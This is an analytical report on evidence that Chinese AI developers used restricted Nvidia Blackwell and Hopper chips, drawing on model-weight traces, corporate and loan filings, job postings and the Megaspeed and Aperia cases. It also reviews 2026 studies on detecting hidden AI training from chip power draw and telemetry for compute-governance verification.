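Suppose a model needed 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A B200 can perform up to 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, but large training runs achieve perhaps 30% of that. Over 75 days, or about 6.5 million seconds, each chip would complete about 8.7 × 10²¹ operations, so the developer would need about 3,400 chips. Over 150 days, it would need half as many. The weights don't record how long the run took or how efficiently the chips worked, and the calculation also assumes that Blackwell chips did the training. DePue and coauthors say in their report that they are not confident in these estimates.

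It also estimates the cost of each of the larger clusters at roughly $200 million to $300 million, at about $70,000 per chip. The per-chip figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report about 36,000 Blackwell chips installed in Malaysia for ByteDance. A developer that rented its chips would have paid only for the time it used.

The total doesn't help to show where the chips came from, because either the chips smuggled into China or those imported by Malaysia could have supplied the developers many times over. In computing power, 12,000 B200s equal about 27,000 H100s, or 4% of Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Those 12,000 chips would also be about 4% of the 275,000 Nvidia chips Epoch estimates Malaysia imported in 2024 and 2025.

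### The claim about Inner Mongolia

In February 2026 an unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. The official believed that the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but published no evidence and would not say how DeepSeek had got them. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that Nvidia declined to comment and that DeepSeek and the US Commerce Department did not respond.

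Similar allegations had already appeared in December 2025, when The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that smugglers had installed Blackwell chips in data centres abroad, waited for the server companies' inspectors to approve them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the account. The report relied on six sources and the smuggling involved "several thousand" chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, which also quotes Nvidia calling such reports "far-fetched". DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment at the time, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

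The official and The Information may have relied on some of the same people or intelligence, but DePue's evidence comes from files that DeepSeek itself published. That evidence strongly supports the claim that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips.

The trace doesn't support the claim about Inner Mongolia in the same way, because a B300 there would leave the same trace as one in Malaysia. Suppose an analyst initially thought there was a 30% chance that DeepSeek had used no Blackwell chips, a 35% chance that it had used smuggled ones in China, and a 35% chance that it had rented them abroad. If the trace rules out the first possibility, the other two rise to 50% each, and the analyst is no closer to choosing between them.

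The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before the release. If the model was DeepSeek-V4, released in April, DeepSeek left at least one such sign in V4-Flash. It may have removed others, or not known about this one. The official's information about DeepSeek's plans may also have been wrong, though such an error would be little evidence of where the chips were.

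A licensed shipment to China is an unlikely explanation, because the United States bars Blackwell sales there and DePue found no reports of licences for these companies. But evidence that DeepSeek runs a data centre in Inner Mongolia would not confirm the official's claim, since the company reportedly plans to fill one there with Huawei chips. An investigator would need evidence that ties Blackwell chips to the building, such as serial numbers, delivery records or a witness who has been inside.

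### Control, purpose and coordination

The trace doesn't show who owned or controlled the chips either. A developer that builds on another company's open model inherits that company's hardware trace, so an analyst has to find out who created the starting weights before inferring who had access to the chips.

The White House adviser Michael Kratsios named the GB300 in his allegation about Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has the layout of a GB200 or GB300 rather than that of a Hopper chip or a B300, which supports his claim about the type of chip. The layout can't show whether Moonshot trained the model on its own servers or on the ones he said it used in Thailand, and renting those might have been legal at the time.

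The weights also don't show why a developer made a model. Anyone can download all six models, which is consistent with ordinary commercial competition, but a cluster that trained one of them could have run other work the following week.

The case for a coordinated plan is also weak. Four companies moved to Blackwell within months of one another, but all four had commercial reasons to want faster chips. The latest models examined from five other Chinese developers carry Hopper traces, which is easier to explain if each company found its own chips than if the state supplied the whole industry. DeepSeek's two models have different layouts, so it seems to have used at least two kinds of Blackwell system. A state programme could still have served a few chosen companies, but an investigator would have to look for it in contracts, payments and orders, because the weights would look the same with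 or without such a programme.

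## Who controls the chips and what they are used for

Investigators search documents to find out who decides what a chip runs, because location checks and hardware traces don't show this. Companies with AI chips borrow money, hire engineers, sign contracts and publish research, and each activity leaves records that weren't made for investigators.

| Record | What it can show | What it usually leaves open |
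|---|---|---|
| Loan and lease filings | Presence, legal owner, lender | How the chips arrived, and who runs them |
| Serial numbers | Maker, first buyer, date of first sale | Later sales |
| Tenders | Buyer and the hardware it asked for | Actual use |
| Research papers | Chips, model, sometimes the aim | Who owns the chips, and since when |
| Job advertisements | Skills needed, sometimes chip models | Quantity, and often location |
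| Insiders | Any of the five claims | Whether the person is right |

### Loans, serial numbers and tenders

A Chinese company that borrows against its servers must register some details in a database run by the central bank's credit agency, according to El Financiero's *Empresa de Alice Huang tenía chips Nvidia prohibidos en China* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Some entries include serial numbers, presumably to stop anyone from pledging the same machine twice. China doesn't forbid buying restricted chips, so the borrower has little reason to disguise them. An entry is therefore good evidence of who claims to own a server, although a dishonest borrower could pledge machines it doesn't have.

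Investigators can trace a serial number to the manufacturer, whose records show the first customer but seldom show later sales. They may therefore establish that a server ended up far from its declared destination without learning who sent it there.

Tenders name the buyer. *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* (Baptista, Potkin and Cherney, 2024) reviewed hundreds of them and found ten Chinese entities that had obtained restricted chips in the months after the US tightened its rules in November 2023. The buyers included a state-run aviation research centre, several universities and the Hubei Earthquake Administration, so a public buyer is weak evidence of a military purpose. The reporters couldn't tell whether the 11 sellers had used stock from before the change. Nvidia said the products had been widely available until then.

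### Megaspeed, link by link

Megaspeed International is a cloud company in Singapore that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, founded in 2023. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. US authorities have investigated since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. The accusation depends on several links:

| Link | Status | Still open |
|---|---|---|
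| Large purchases of Nvidia hardware | Documented | How many chips arrived |
| Ownership by Swiftdata, a Singapore company | Documented | Who controls Swiftdata |
| Operations in Southeast Asia | Documented | Whether all the imported chips are still there |
| Contracts with an Alibaba subsidiary | Documented | Who used the chips |
| Diversion to China by Megaspeed | Alleged, and denied | Any published record of a transfer |
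| Restricted chips at a Shanghai site with ties to Megaspeed | Documented | Whether Megaspeed supplied any of them |

Trade records show more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, between June 2024 and June 2025, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* describes 110 contract approvals from Megaspeed's internal records, which Reuters reviewed and which were worth $13.3 billion. One records a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems, and another a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, which fits a rack of 72 chips much better than a single server. If so, the 440 systems would hold about 32,000 chips. But both entries were changes to an existing agreement, so they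 may overlap, and the approvals don't show that the systems were delivered.

In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). A trade database shows an Nvidia circuit board reaching Speedmatrix after that, in November, though it could have come from another supplier or been a replacement part.

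Ownership is harder to trace. Megaspeed began as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. For *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026), The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address and found an interior design firm, whose co-founder said they knew neither company. Swiftdata's only director joined Megaspeed's board in 2023, on the day Alice Huang left it. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. Singapore has since barred her from the country for giving investigators inaccurate information about her role, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. A company register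 lists the legal owner, who may hold the shares for somebody else. A shareholders' agreement or a bank's list of who may approve payments would be better evidence of control.

Malaysia's trade ministry has confirmed that Speedmatrix rents space in Malaysian data centres and brings in its own servers. In December 2025 Megaspeed said that the ministry, BIS and Nvidia had inspected its operations and found no evidence of illicit transfers. The ministry answered in November 2026 that its visits were routine and that it had "never cleared" either company. Both statements could be true, because inspectors can find nothing wrong in a hall without checking whether every imported chip is there. Customs officers are now checking for re-exports, and the ministry had announced no finding of wrongdoing by 13 November, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal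 chip re-exports*. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips. The count will be much more convincing if the firm matches serial numbers to purchase records, because borrowed machines could otherwise hide a shortfall.

The best-documented customer is Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's procurement company in Singapore. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment to Apex, which could claim it if Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba was a major customer of Megaspeed's cloud service. So Speedmatrix may own a chip and Apex may have a claim on it, while a tenant named in neither record decides what it runs. The contracts Reuters reviewed don't identify the final users or show access from China or shipments there.

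The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November, citing a risk of diversion. A listing on that ground requires less evidence than a conviction. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). That statement does not address whether Alibaba's engineers used the chips remotely.

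Remote use can also leave records. In a separate 2025 case, four Chinese nationals reportedly flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data for 300 servers that their employer had rented. Shilov notes in *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country* that this broke no Malaysian law. The drives would be good evidence of who controlled the chips and what they were used for, even though the chips never left Malaysia.

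### The servers in Shanghai

On 13 November 2026 Bloomberg reported on 193 servers at a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. A Chinese company had pledged them as collateral for a loan in January 2025 and valued them at 485 million yuan ($73 million). Alice Huang also founded that company's parent, Shanghai Longteng, but gave up her shares in 2017. Huang Yu, whom The Information identified as her sister, then held a majority stake until January 2026.

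Dell made 22 of the servers, which contained H800 chips, and Super Micro made 52, which contained H100s or H200s. The Taiwanese company Gigabyte made the other 119, but the filings don't identify their chips, according to Nairametrics' *Jensen Huang scandal* (2026). Bloomberg gave the Dell serial numbers to a person familiar with the sale, who confirmed that the buyer was Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company that was once an official Nvidia partner.

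Dell said it had stopped selling to Aperia in February 2025 over concerns about diversion. Singapore arrested Aperia's chief executive that month on fraud charges, and he has pleaded not guilty. Aperia denies wrongdoing. In July 2026 Singapore's police said three Aperia companies would also face fraud charges, because their officers had allegedly told Dell and other suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. Mohan (2026) reports in *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* that the police statement doesn't mention Nvidia chips or Megaspeed. It's therefore unclear whether the charges cover these 22 servers.

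The serial numbers therefore connect Shanghai to Aperia, not to Megaspeed. Megaspeed's connection to the site is less direct. In a 2024 presentation, it used an image of the project to describe its largest data centre, and a company active there, Shanghai Shuoyao, says it is a Megaspeed service provider. Bloomberg calls the chips smuggled, but H800s were legal to sell to China until the rules changed in 2023, and the published accounts don't give the date of Dell's sale.

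That doubt doesn't apply to a second discovery. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reported on 27 November that Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan. Bloomberg's reporters entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database, which listed it as a Gigabyte GB300 system. Gigabyte then traced it to a Malaysian customer and a shipment in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte said it didn't know how the rack had reached Shanghai, and declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reported Gigabyte's statement that the original delivery was a sample with the required export permits.

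This is strong evidence that Blackwell chips have reached the mainland. It is weak evidence about the six published models, since DePue estimated that Kimi K3 alone needed about 4,500 Blackwell chips.

A customs record shows another possible route. In May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan, a company with hardware at the same site, received $11 million of goods by air from Malaysia. The papers described them as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers. The price was $264,108 each, which implies about 42 units and fits servers with Hopper chips. The mismatch is a good reason to look for the sender's export papers, though a clerk could have copied the wrong description.

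The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) describes further loan and lease filings that Reuters found. The filings cover up to 764 servers and modules, with much of the equipment at the Shanghai site, but don't establish that any contained restricted chips. One entry lists 1,024 processors with a combined speed of 989 petaflops, or 989,000 trillion operations a second. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the borrower may have multiplied that figure by 1,000. The H200 and H800 have the same speed as the H100. The processors were therefore likely some kind of Hopper chip, but the entry doesn't show whether they entered China legally.

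### Chang Guang's 16 chips

Chang Guang Satellite Technology operates Jilin-1, China's largest commercial satellite network. In a July 2025 paper, its scientists reported training CGEarthEye, a model that analyses Jilin-1's images, on 16 Nvidia A800 chips. This is unusually direct evidence of how chips were used, because it comes from the people who used them.

The company also wrote in a stock exchange filing that its target-detection technology helps to build a database of military targets, "increasing the military utility of massive volumes of remote sensing data", according to Mint. A company that risks American sanctions has little reason to invent a military use, although companies do exaggerate to impress investors. However, the statement is about the company's technology in general, and CGEarthEye could also map crops or floods.

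Iran's Revolutionary Guard bought a satellite from the Jilin-1 network in September 2024, according to leaked Iranian documents that the Financial Times obtained. The newspaper reported that Iranian commanders used the satellite to photograph American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan in March 2026, before and after strikes on them. China's foreign ministry called the report untrue. In May the US State Department sanctioned Chang Guang for supplying imagery that it said had helped Iran carry out strikes.

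CNBC connected the paper to the satellite in December, using records from Tesari, a private intelligence firm that also works for the US government. The records show that Chang Guang trained a model, and the Iranian documents indicate that Iran had a satellite, but neither shows that anyone ran CGEarthEye on that satellite's images. Iran bought the satellite ten months before the paper appeared, and an officer can find a large air base in a photograph without AI. A processing log or a software licence in the sales contract could provide the missing evidence.

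The paper also doesn't give the date Chang Guang acquired the chips. NDTV Profit explains that selling the A800 to commercial users in China was legal during parts of 2022 and 2023, but selling it to military users was not. Whether the sale was legal therefore depends on its date and on whether the seller should have treated Chang Guang as a military user. Nvidia said it stopped selling the A800 in 2023 and that its deliveries to China had complied with US rules. Chang Guang didn't respond to CNBC.

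Investigators found the sixteen chips because the scientists wanted to publish. They fit in two ordinary servers, so a satellite search or a count of national imports would miss them. Sixteen is also far fewer than the 758 H100s at which the remote access rule starts to apply.

### What companies reveal when they hire

Job advertisements are useful for a similar reason, since a company has to describe the work to attract the right people. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examines advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. One ByteDance post requires experience with CUDA and TensorRT-LLM, software for Nvidia chips. Another favours candidates who know the Chinese chips Ascend and Cambricon. Moonshot was hiring people to buy cloud computing and data centres, and DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia.

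The researchers fairly call the first ByteDance post a "smoking gun" for the use of Nvidia chips in inference, but it doesn't show that the chips were restricted, because Nvidia has sold several weaker models to China legally. Engineers also don't have to work near the chips. An advertisement from Shanghai Shuoyao was more informative because it was for engineers to work on H100s and H200s at an address half a kilometre from the Yangtze River Delta Project. The loan filings from January 2025 list servers with the same kinds of chip at that site.

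Wu and colleagues found nothing about renting chips abroad. Suppose a company that rents chips abroad has a 10% chance of mentioning it in an advertisement. Finding no mention would then lower the estimated probability that a company rents abroad only slightly, from 50% to 47%.

Some of Z.ai's posts name government institutions and state-owned companies as target customers. Others advertise jobs selling to large companies in the United States. You would expect both from a company looking for customers.

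### Models with no stated hardware

Hugging Face researchers searched the descriptions, papers and code of about 4,000 widely downloaded models and found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40%. They found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models. Some of those signs may be misleading, since code that supports Nvidia chips doesn't prove that the developer trained on them.

Secrecy is at least as common outside China. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists the training hardware for only 38% of closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose which chips trained which model. Some developers keep this information secret for the usual commercial reasons, and many probably leave it out because nobody asks for it.

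Suppose 40% of developers with lawful chips don't disclose their hardware, compared with 80% of those with diverted chips. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which makes it as weak a sign of diversion as a slow reply to a location check. Silence would be more informative if a developer had named its chips for every earlier model and stopped just after a new export rule. Even then, the developer might have switched to Chinese chips. News reports have often said DeepSeek trains on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the researchers found no mention of this in DeepSeek's model descriptions or technical reports.

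### Insiders and rewards

An insider who was close enough to the work can supply what all these records lack. The engineer who schedules the jobs knows what the chips run and perhaps for whom, while a salesman may know only what the customer told him. The person who confirmed Aperia's purchase could describe the first sale, but not necessarily what happened afterwards.

Anonymous testimony is most useful when it leads to something others can check. A reporter with a list of serial numbers could test a source by adding a few invented ones and seeing whether the source confirms those too. Sources with an interest in the outcome can also be right. Culper Research, which had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, drew attention to Speedmatrix's pledge to Apex in May 2026, and The Straits Times later found the pledge in corporate records. Culper's larger claim, that Alibaba may have financed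 Megaspeed's purchases with billions of dollars, needs payment records to support it.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects because of their information. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not fire or harass people for lawful reports. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, but it still needed House approval before going to the president, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

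Because the reward depends on successful enforcement, informants have little to gain from inventing a story. But the bill would work best against companies with money in the United States. A front company that closes after one shipment may never pay a fine, and American law can do little to protect an engineer in Shanghai from an employer there. And because the bill rewards evidence of illegal exports, an insider who knows only that a lawful cluster does military work might get nothing.

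### Documents that would show state direction

The Shanghai filings show some state involvement. A leasing company owned by a local government agency lent 90 million yuan to Shanghai Kezhan, which listed a Blackwell server in the loan documents. An arm of AVIC, a state-backed aviation and defence group, financed 128 servers for another company. These lenders may have known what they were financing, but a state-owned lender can lend to earn interest against good collateral, like any other lender. The financing would be much stronger evidence of military use if AVIC had also reserved time on the servers.

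US authorities also suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, an allegation Beijing calls groundless. Nobody has proved it publicly, and even proof that she spied wouldn't show that the state chose what the chips ran.

In Xinjiang, where one state-owned site accounts for most of the planned chips, officials offer investors a 20% discount on electricity, according to Tom's Hardware. The discount is clearly state support, but it's also slight evidence against state direction, because a government that could order companies to build there would have less need to offer discounts.

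The contracts and orders behind a deployment would be more useful than the identity of a lender:

| Document | Firms pursuing the same market | State direction |
|---|---|---|
| Loan agreement | Repayment from rents or sales | Money released when a government task is complete |
| Computing contract | Capacity for whoever pays | An agency reserves capacity and sets the work |
| Purchase approval | The company chooses its chips and supplier | A ministry or military unit sets the quantity |
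| Job records | Each company's own products | The same government project number at several companies |
| Acceptance report | The customer checks speed and price | A military unit tests the model for its own task |

The dates of the evidence matter as much as its contents. If a ministry praised or subsidised four companies after they had bought their chips, it could have been responding to a market that already existed. A ministry order that predates the purchases and matches the quantities each company later bought would be very hard to explain without coordination. To show that the work was also military, investigators would need the contract or test report for the finished model, because a civilian ministry could have issued the same order for a weather service.

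## Measuring what the chips are computing

An operator can forge contracts and job records, or refuse to hand them over. An inspector with access to the building could instead measure the chips while they run. Chips draw electricity in different patterns during training and inference, and several studies in 2026 tested how well sensor readings can distinguish the two.

### The rhythm of training

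A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each step of training, a chip runs the model on a batch of tokens (the forward pass), works out how each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass) and then changes the weights (the optimiser update). The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a token takes roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). The optimiser update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly does little computation. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this lull is the clearest sign of training.

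When many chips train one model together, they have to exchange results before the next step can begin. Their power draw drops at the same moment and then rises again, typically about once a second. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that a large cluster can shed 80% to 95% of its load within a fraction of a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured swings of tens of megawatts per data centre in large H100 clusters.

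*The Cost of Context* (2026) describes the two phases of inference. The chip first reads the whole prompt at once, in a short burst of high power. It then generates the answer one token at a time, which takes less power but lasts longer. A busy chatbot has many users whose requests start and finish at different times, so its total power use fluctuates irregularly.

### Why an outside sensor needs less trust

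Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry, the chip's own readings of its power draw, memory use and so on. They took nine readings once a second, which doesn't slow the chip down. But the operator's own software collects the readings, so a dishonest operator could report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method needs hardware that protects and signs the readings. No such hardware exists yet, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

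An inspector can avoid this problem by clamping their own current probe around the cable that powers the chip. The probe picks up the magnetic field around the cable, so the operator can change the recording only by changing the work the chip does. The inspector still has to make sure that nobody tampers with the probe and that the chip gets all its power through that cable.

A probe can also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers recovered a model's architecture and weights from physical signals, so an operator could reasonably object to a fast probe beside its chips. Their probe took about ten million readings a second, but the method was still about 95% accurate with 1/256 as many readings. A slower probe might therefore be an acceptable compromise, although the study didn't test how much information it would leak.

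### Classifiers

Inspectors can judge a recording in two ways. A *classifier*, trained on labelled examples of permitted and prohibited work, identifies which kind a new recording resembles. A *signature check*, trained only on the work the operator has declared, flags any recording that looks different.

Gargiulo and Kulp built a classifier from 930 five-second recordings of a single H200. The chip ran 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting numbers and copying data. The classifier first separates AI work from other work, then training from inference. It was 97% accurate on models that weren't in its training data, compared with 55% for always answering "training". Three of the 17 models belong to the Qwen3 family, so some of the models it was tested on were closely related to ones it had learned from. The inference recordings covered the chip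 processing prompts but not generating answers.

Rahman and Tajdari covered more hardware, running 1,404 tests on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, in machines with up to eight chips. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at separating training from everything else. After learning from eight of the types, it was at least 99% accurate on the ninth. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second samples that contained no training, so if training is rare on the monitored chips, most flags will be false.

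### A signature check on one chip

On 24 November 2026 Tom Kimpson, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, published *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, which tests a signature check that uses an outside probe. He had found no earlier test of this kind. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The chip ran a language model with 168 million weights, compared with hundreds of billions in a large commercial model. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle.

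The check divides the recording into five-second windows and scores how far each one departs from the declared work. Kimpson set the threshold at the score exceeded by 5% of the windows in separate recordings of declared work. Although the check was built without examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways.

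He then ran the check as a continuous monitor that raises an alarm when the check flags three out of five successive windows. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. Kimpson counts as detected the 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. The episodes lasted from about five seconds to four minutes. In 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one alarm.

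| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Classifier | Classifier | Signature check |
| Signal | Current, from an outside probe | The chip's own telemetry | Current, from an outside probe |
| Hardware | One H200 | Nine GPU types, up to eight chips together | One H200 |
| Main result | 97% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy | At least 99.9% of prohibited training windows flagged |
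| An alarm means | Training | Training | Undeclared work |

Kimpson also built a classifier for the same chip. It detected all 188 episodes too, but raised three false alarms compared with the signature check's one. These are too few false alarms to show that signature checks are more reliable. Their main advantage is that the inspector doesn't need examples of every kind of prohibited work.

Classifiers can also be unpredictable on new recordings. Kimpson tested two that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, both developed using recordings from the same model of chip as his. One misclassified 2.4% of his prompt reading as training, and the other misclassified all of it.

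A signature check, by contrast, requires the inspector to record everything the operator is allowed to do. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the check flagged all prompt reading. Recording on one day isn't enough either. In a small side test, a check based on a few minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the text generation he had recorded on other days.

Disguised work can defeat either kind of check, and a bad reference recording can defeat a signature check without any warning.

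### 11,400 alarms an hour

An inspector could tolerate one false alarm every 8.8 hours from a single chip. At the same rate, 100,000 chips doing only declared work would raise about 11,400 false alarms an hour (100,000 / 8.8). If a team of inspectors could investigate ten alarms a day, each chip could raise a false alarm only once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years, so the rate would have to be about 27,000 times lower.

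The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours Kimpson monitored it, and his one alarm came while it was idle. He monitored declared text generation for only 28 minutes. There were no alarms in that time, but he calculates that the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. Across 100,000 chips generating text, that could mean anywhere from zero to 630,000 false alarms an hour. The monitoring test did not include prompt reading.

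The largest training runs use thousands of chips for weeks, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for chips that raise them together. Suppose each chip raises a false alarm every 8.8 hours on average, independently of the others, and each alarm lasts ten seconds. Across 12,500 servers with eight chips each, false alarms from two chips in the same server would overlap about 25 times an hour. False alarms from three would overlap only about once every 42 hours.

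But false alarms can have a common cause. If an operator installs a new version of its chatbot, every chip that runs it may stop matching the reference recording at once. Waiting for three alarms wouldn't help, so the operator would have to declare the update and let inspectors record it first.

Adding a different kind of signal may help more. Inspectors could also measure traffic through network switches, because chips in a large training run exchange far more data than chips that only answer questions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests communication patterns as a sign of the largest training runs, along with the number of chips and steady, heavy use. If a current check and a traffic check each wrongly flag 1% of honest hours, and their errors are independent, both will flag the same honest hour only 0.01% of the time. Both checks might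 still misclassify the chatbot update.

Inspectors could also compare telemetry with readings from an outside meter, which would make false telemetry harder to sustain. Rahman and Tajdari did this on a small scale, comparing a desktop computer's reported power with a smart plug's readings for 49 workloads.

### One meter for a whole building

A meter on the building's power supply would replace 100,000 streams of alarms with one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their program cuts the power record into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly each piece repeats at frequencies from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for a strong rhythm whose frequency changes only slowly from one piece to the next. In real training, the rhythm drifts like this because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, whereas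 inference produces only scattered peaks.

When the simulated operator made no attempt to hide, the program detected training in at least 96% of five-minute samples and wrongly flagged 1% of samples without a large training run. There are 288 such samples in a day, so one building would still produce about three false flags a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the samples, much as an analyst multiplies independent likelihood ratios. Each sample gets the value

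evidence = 1 / (2√*p*)

where *p* is roughly the share of samples without a large training run that look at least as suspicious. The program multiplies these values and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A sample with *p* = 0.01 has a value of 5, so five in a row are enough (5⁵ = 3,125). An unremarkable sample with *p* = 0.5 has a value of 0.7 and lowers the product. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the method raised three false alarms, or about one every two years for each building.

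That is far more manageable than 11,400 an hour, but all the power records came from a mathematical model. The researchers plan to test the method on a real group of chips with an outside meter but don't yet have the equipment.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data centre with 83,000 GB200 chips. Synchronised training there can make the whole site's power draw swing, which could damage equipment or destabilise the grid. Meta's engineers wrote software to even out the load, and the swings disappeared. So a data centre with no visible power swings may still be training a model, and its operator may have removed them for an ordinary engineering reason.

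Existing meters may also be too slow. In the simulations, the meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When it averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32%. The power supplies in Meta's racks average each reading over one second, and Meta records the readings only every few seconds, so inspectors would probably have to install their own meters.

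Even a good meter detects training only by its regular rhythm, and large batches of inference or a repetitive scientific program could produce a similar one. If customers are allowed to train small models in the building, the meter would also detect that training, and inspectors would have to find out which job caused the alarm.

It is harder still to measure how much computing took place. A chip's power draw can be written as

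power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The energy per operation depends on the kind of arithmetic and the numbers involved, so the same meter reading can come from many different amounts of computing. In their study of covert computing, Kimpson and colleagues measured this range on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, the energy total couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. Re-running the declared work, together with other restrictions on the operator, reduced the figure to 5.9%. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that equals the capacity of 5,900 chips, more than the roughly 4,500 that DePue estimated for Kimi K3.

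In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that identifying work from power use would probably be difficult against a state, though more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The newer results are encouraging, but none of the newer studies tested its detector on measurements from more than eight chips working together. In Kimpson's study, the operator declared only three kinds of work, all with one small model. A cloud company may run thousands of programs for customers who change them every day, and nobody has tested how many reference recordings would be needed to identify them.

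### Training for what purpose

Even with all these problems solved, a detector that always identified training correctly would not have shown what Chang Guang's model was for. It would only have confirmed that the company's 16 chips trained a model, which its scientists had already published.

Detecting training wouldn't by itself make a military purpose more likely. If half of all commercial clusters and half of all military ones are training a model at any given time, the likelihood ratio is 1. Finding no training wouldn't rule out a military purpose either, since an army could use its chips to run a downloaded model. A classifier would also put a weather forecast and a simulated nuclear explosion in the same non-AI category.

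A signature check has the same limit. An alarm from Kimpson's check means only that the chip is doing something its operator hasn't declared. The check raised alarms almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged every window of a run in which the model learned nothing because every change to its weights was discarded.

Rahman and Tajdari point out that telemetry protects customers' privacy because it includes none of their data, code or weights. Companies may accept such monitoring for that reason, but the excluded information could help distinguish a shopping assistant from a weapon.

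To learn the purpose, investigators would need evidence about the data, the model or the customer. Specialised training data can be very informative. Suppose 40% of military image models are trained on large sets of labelled radar images of warships, compared with 0.5% of civilian ones. Finding such a set would then have a likelihood ratio of 80, raising a 2% probability of a military purpose to 62%. Finding ordinary web pages would hardly change the estimate, because developers train language models of every kind on them.

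Inspectors could also test what the finished model does. If it recognises 30 classes of submarine but can't tell a ferry from a tanker, a port authority probably didn't order it. But many models are less specialised. A university, a drug company and a weapons laboratory could all want the same model of how proteins fold, so testing it wouldn't show which of them it was for.

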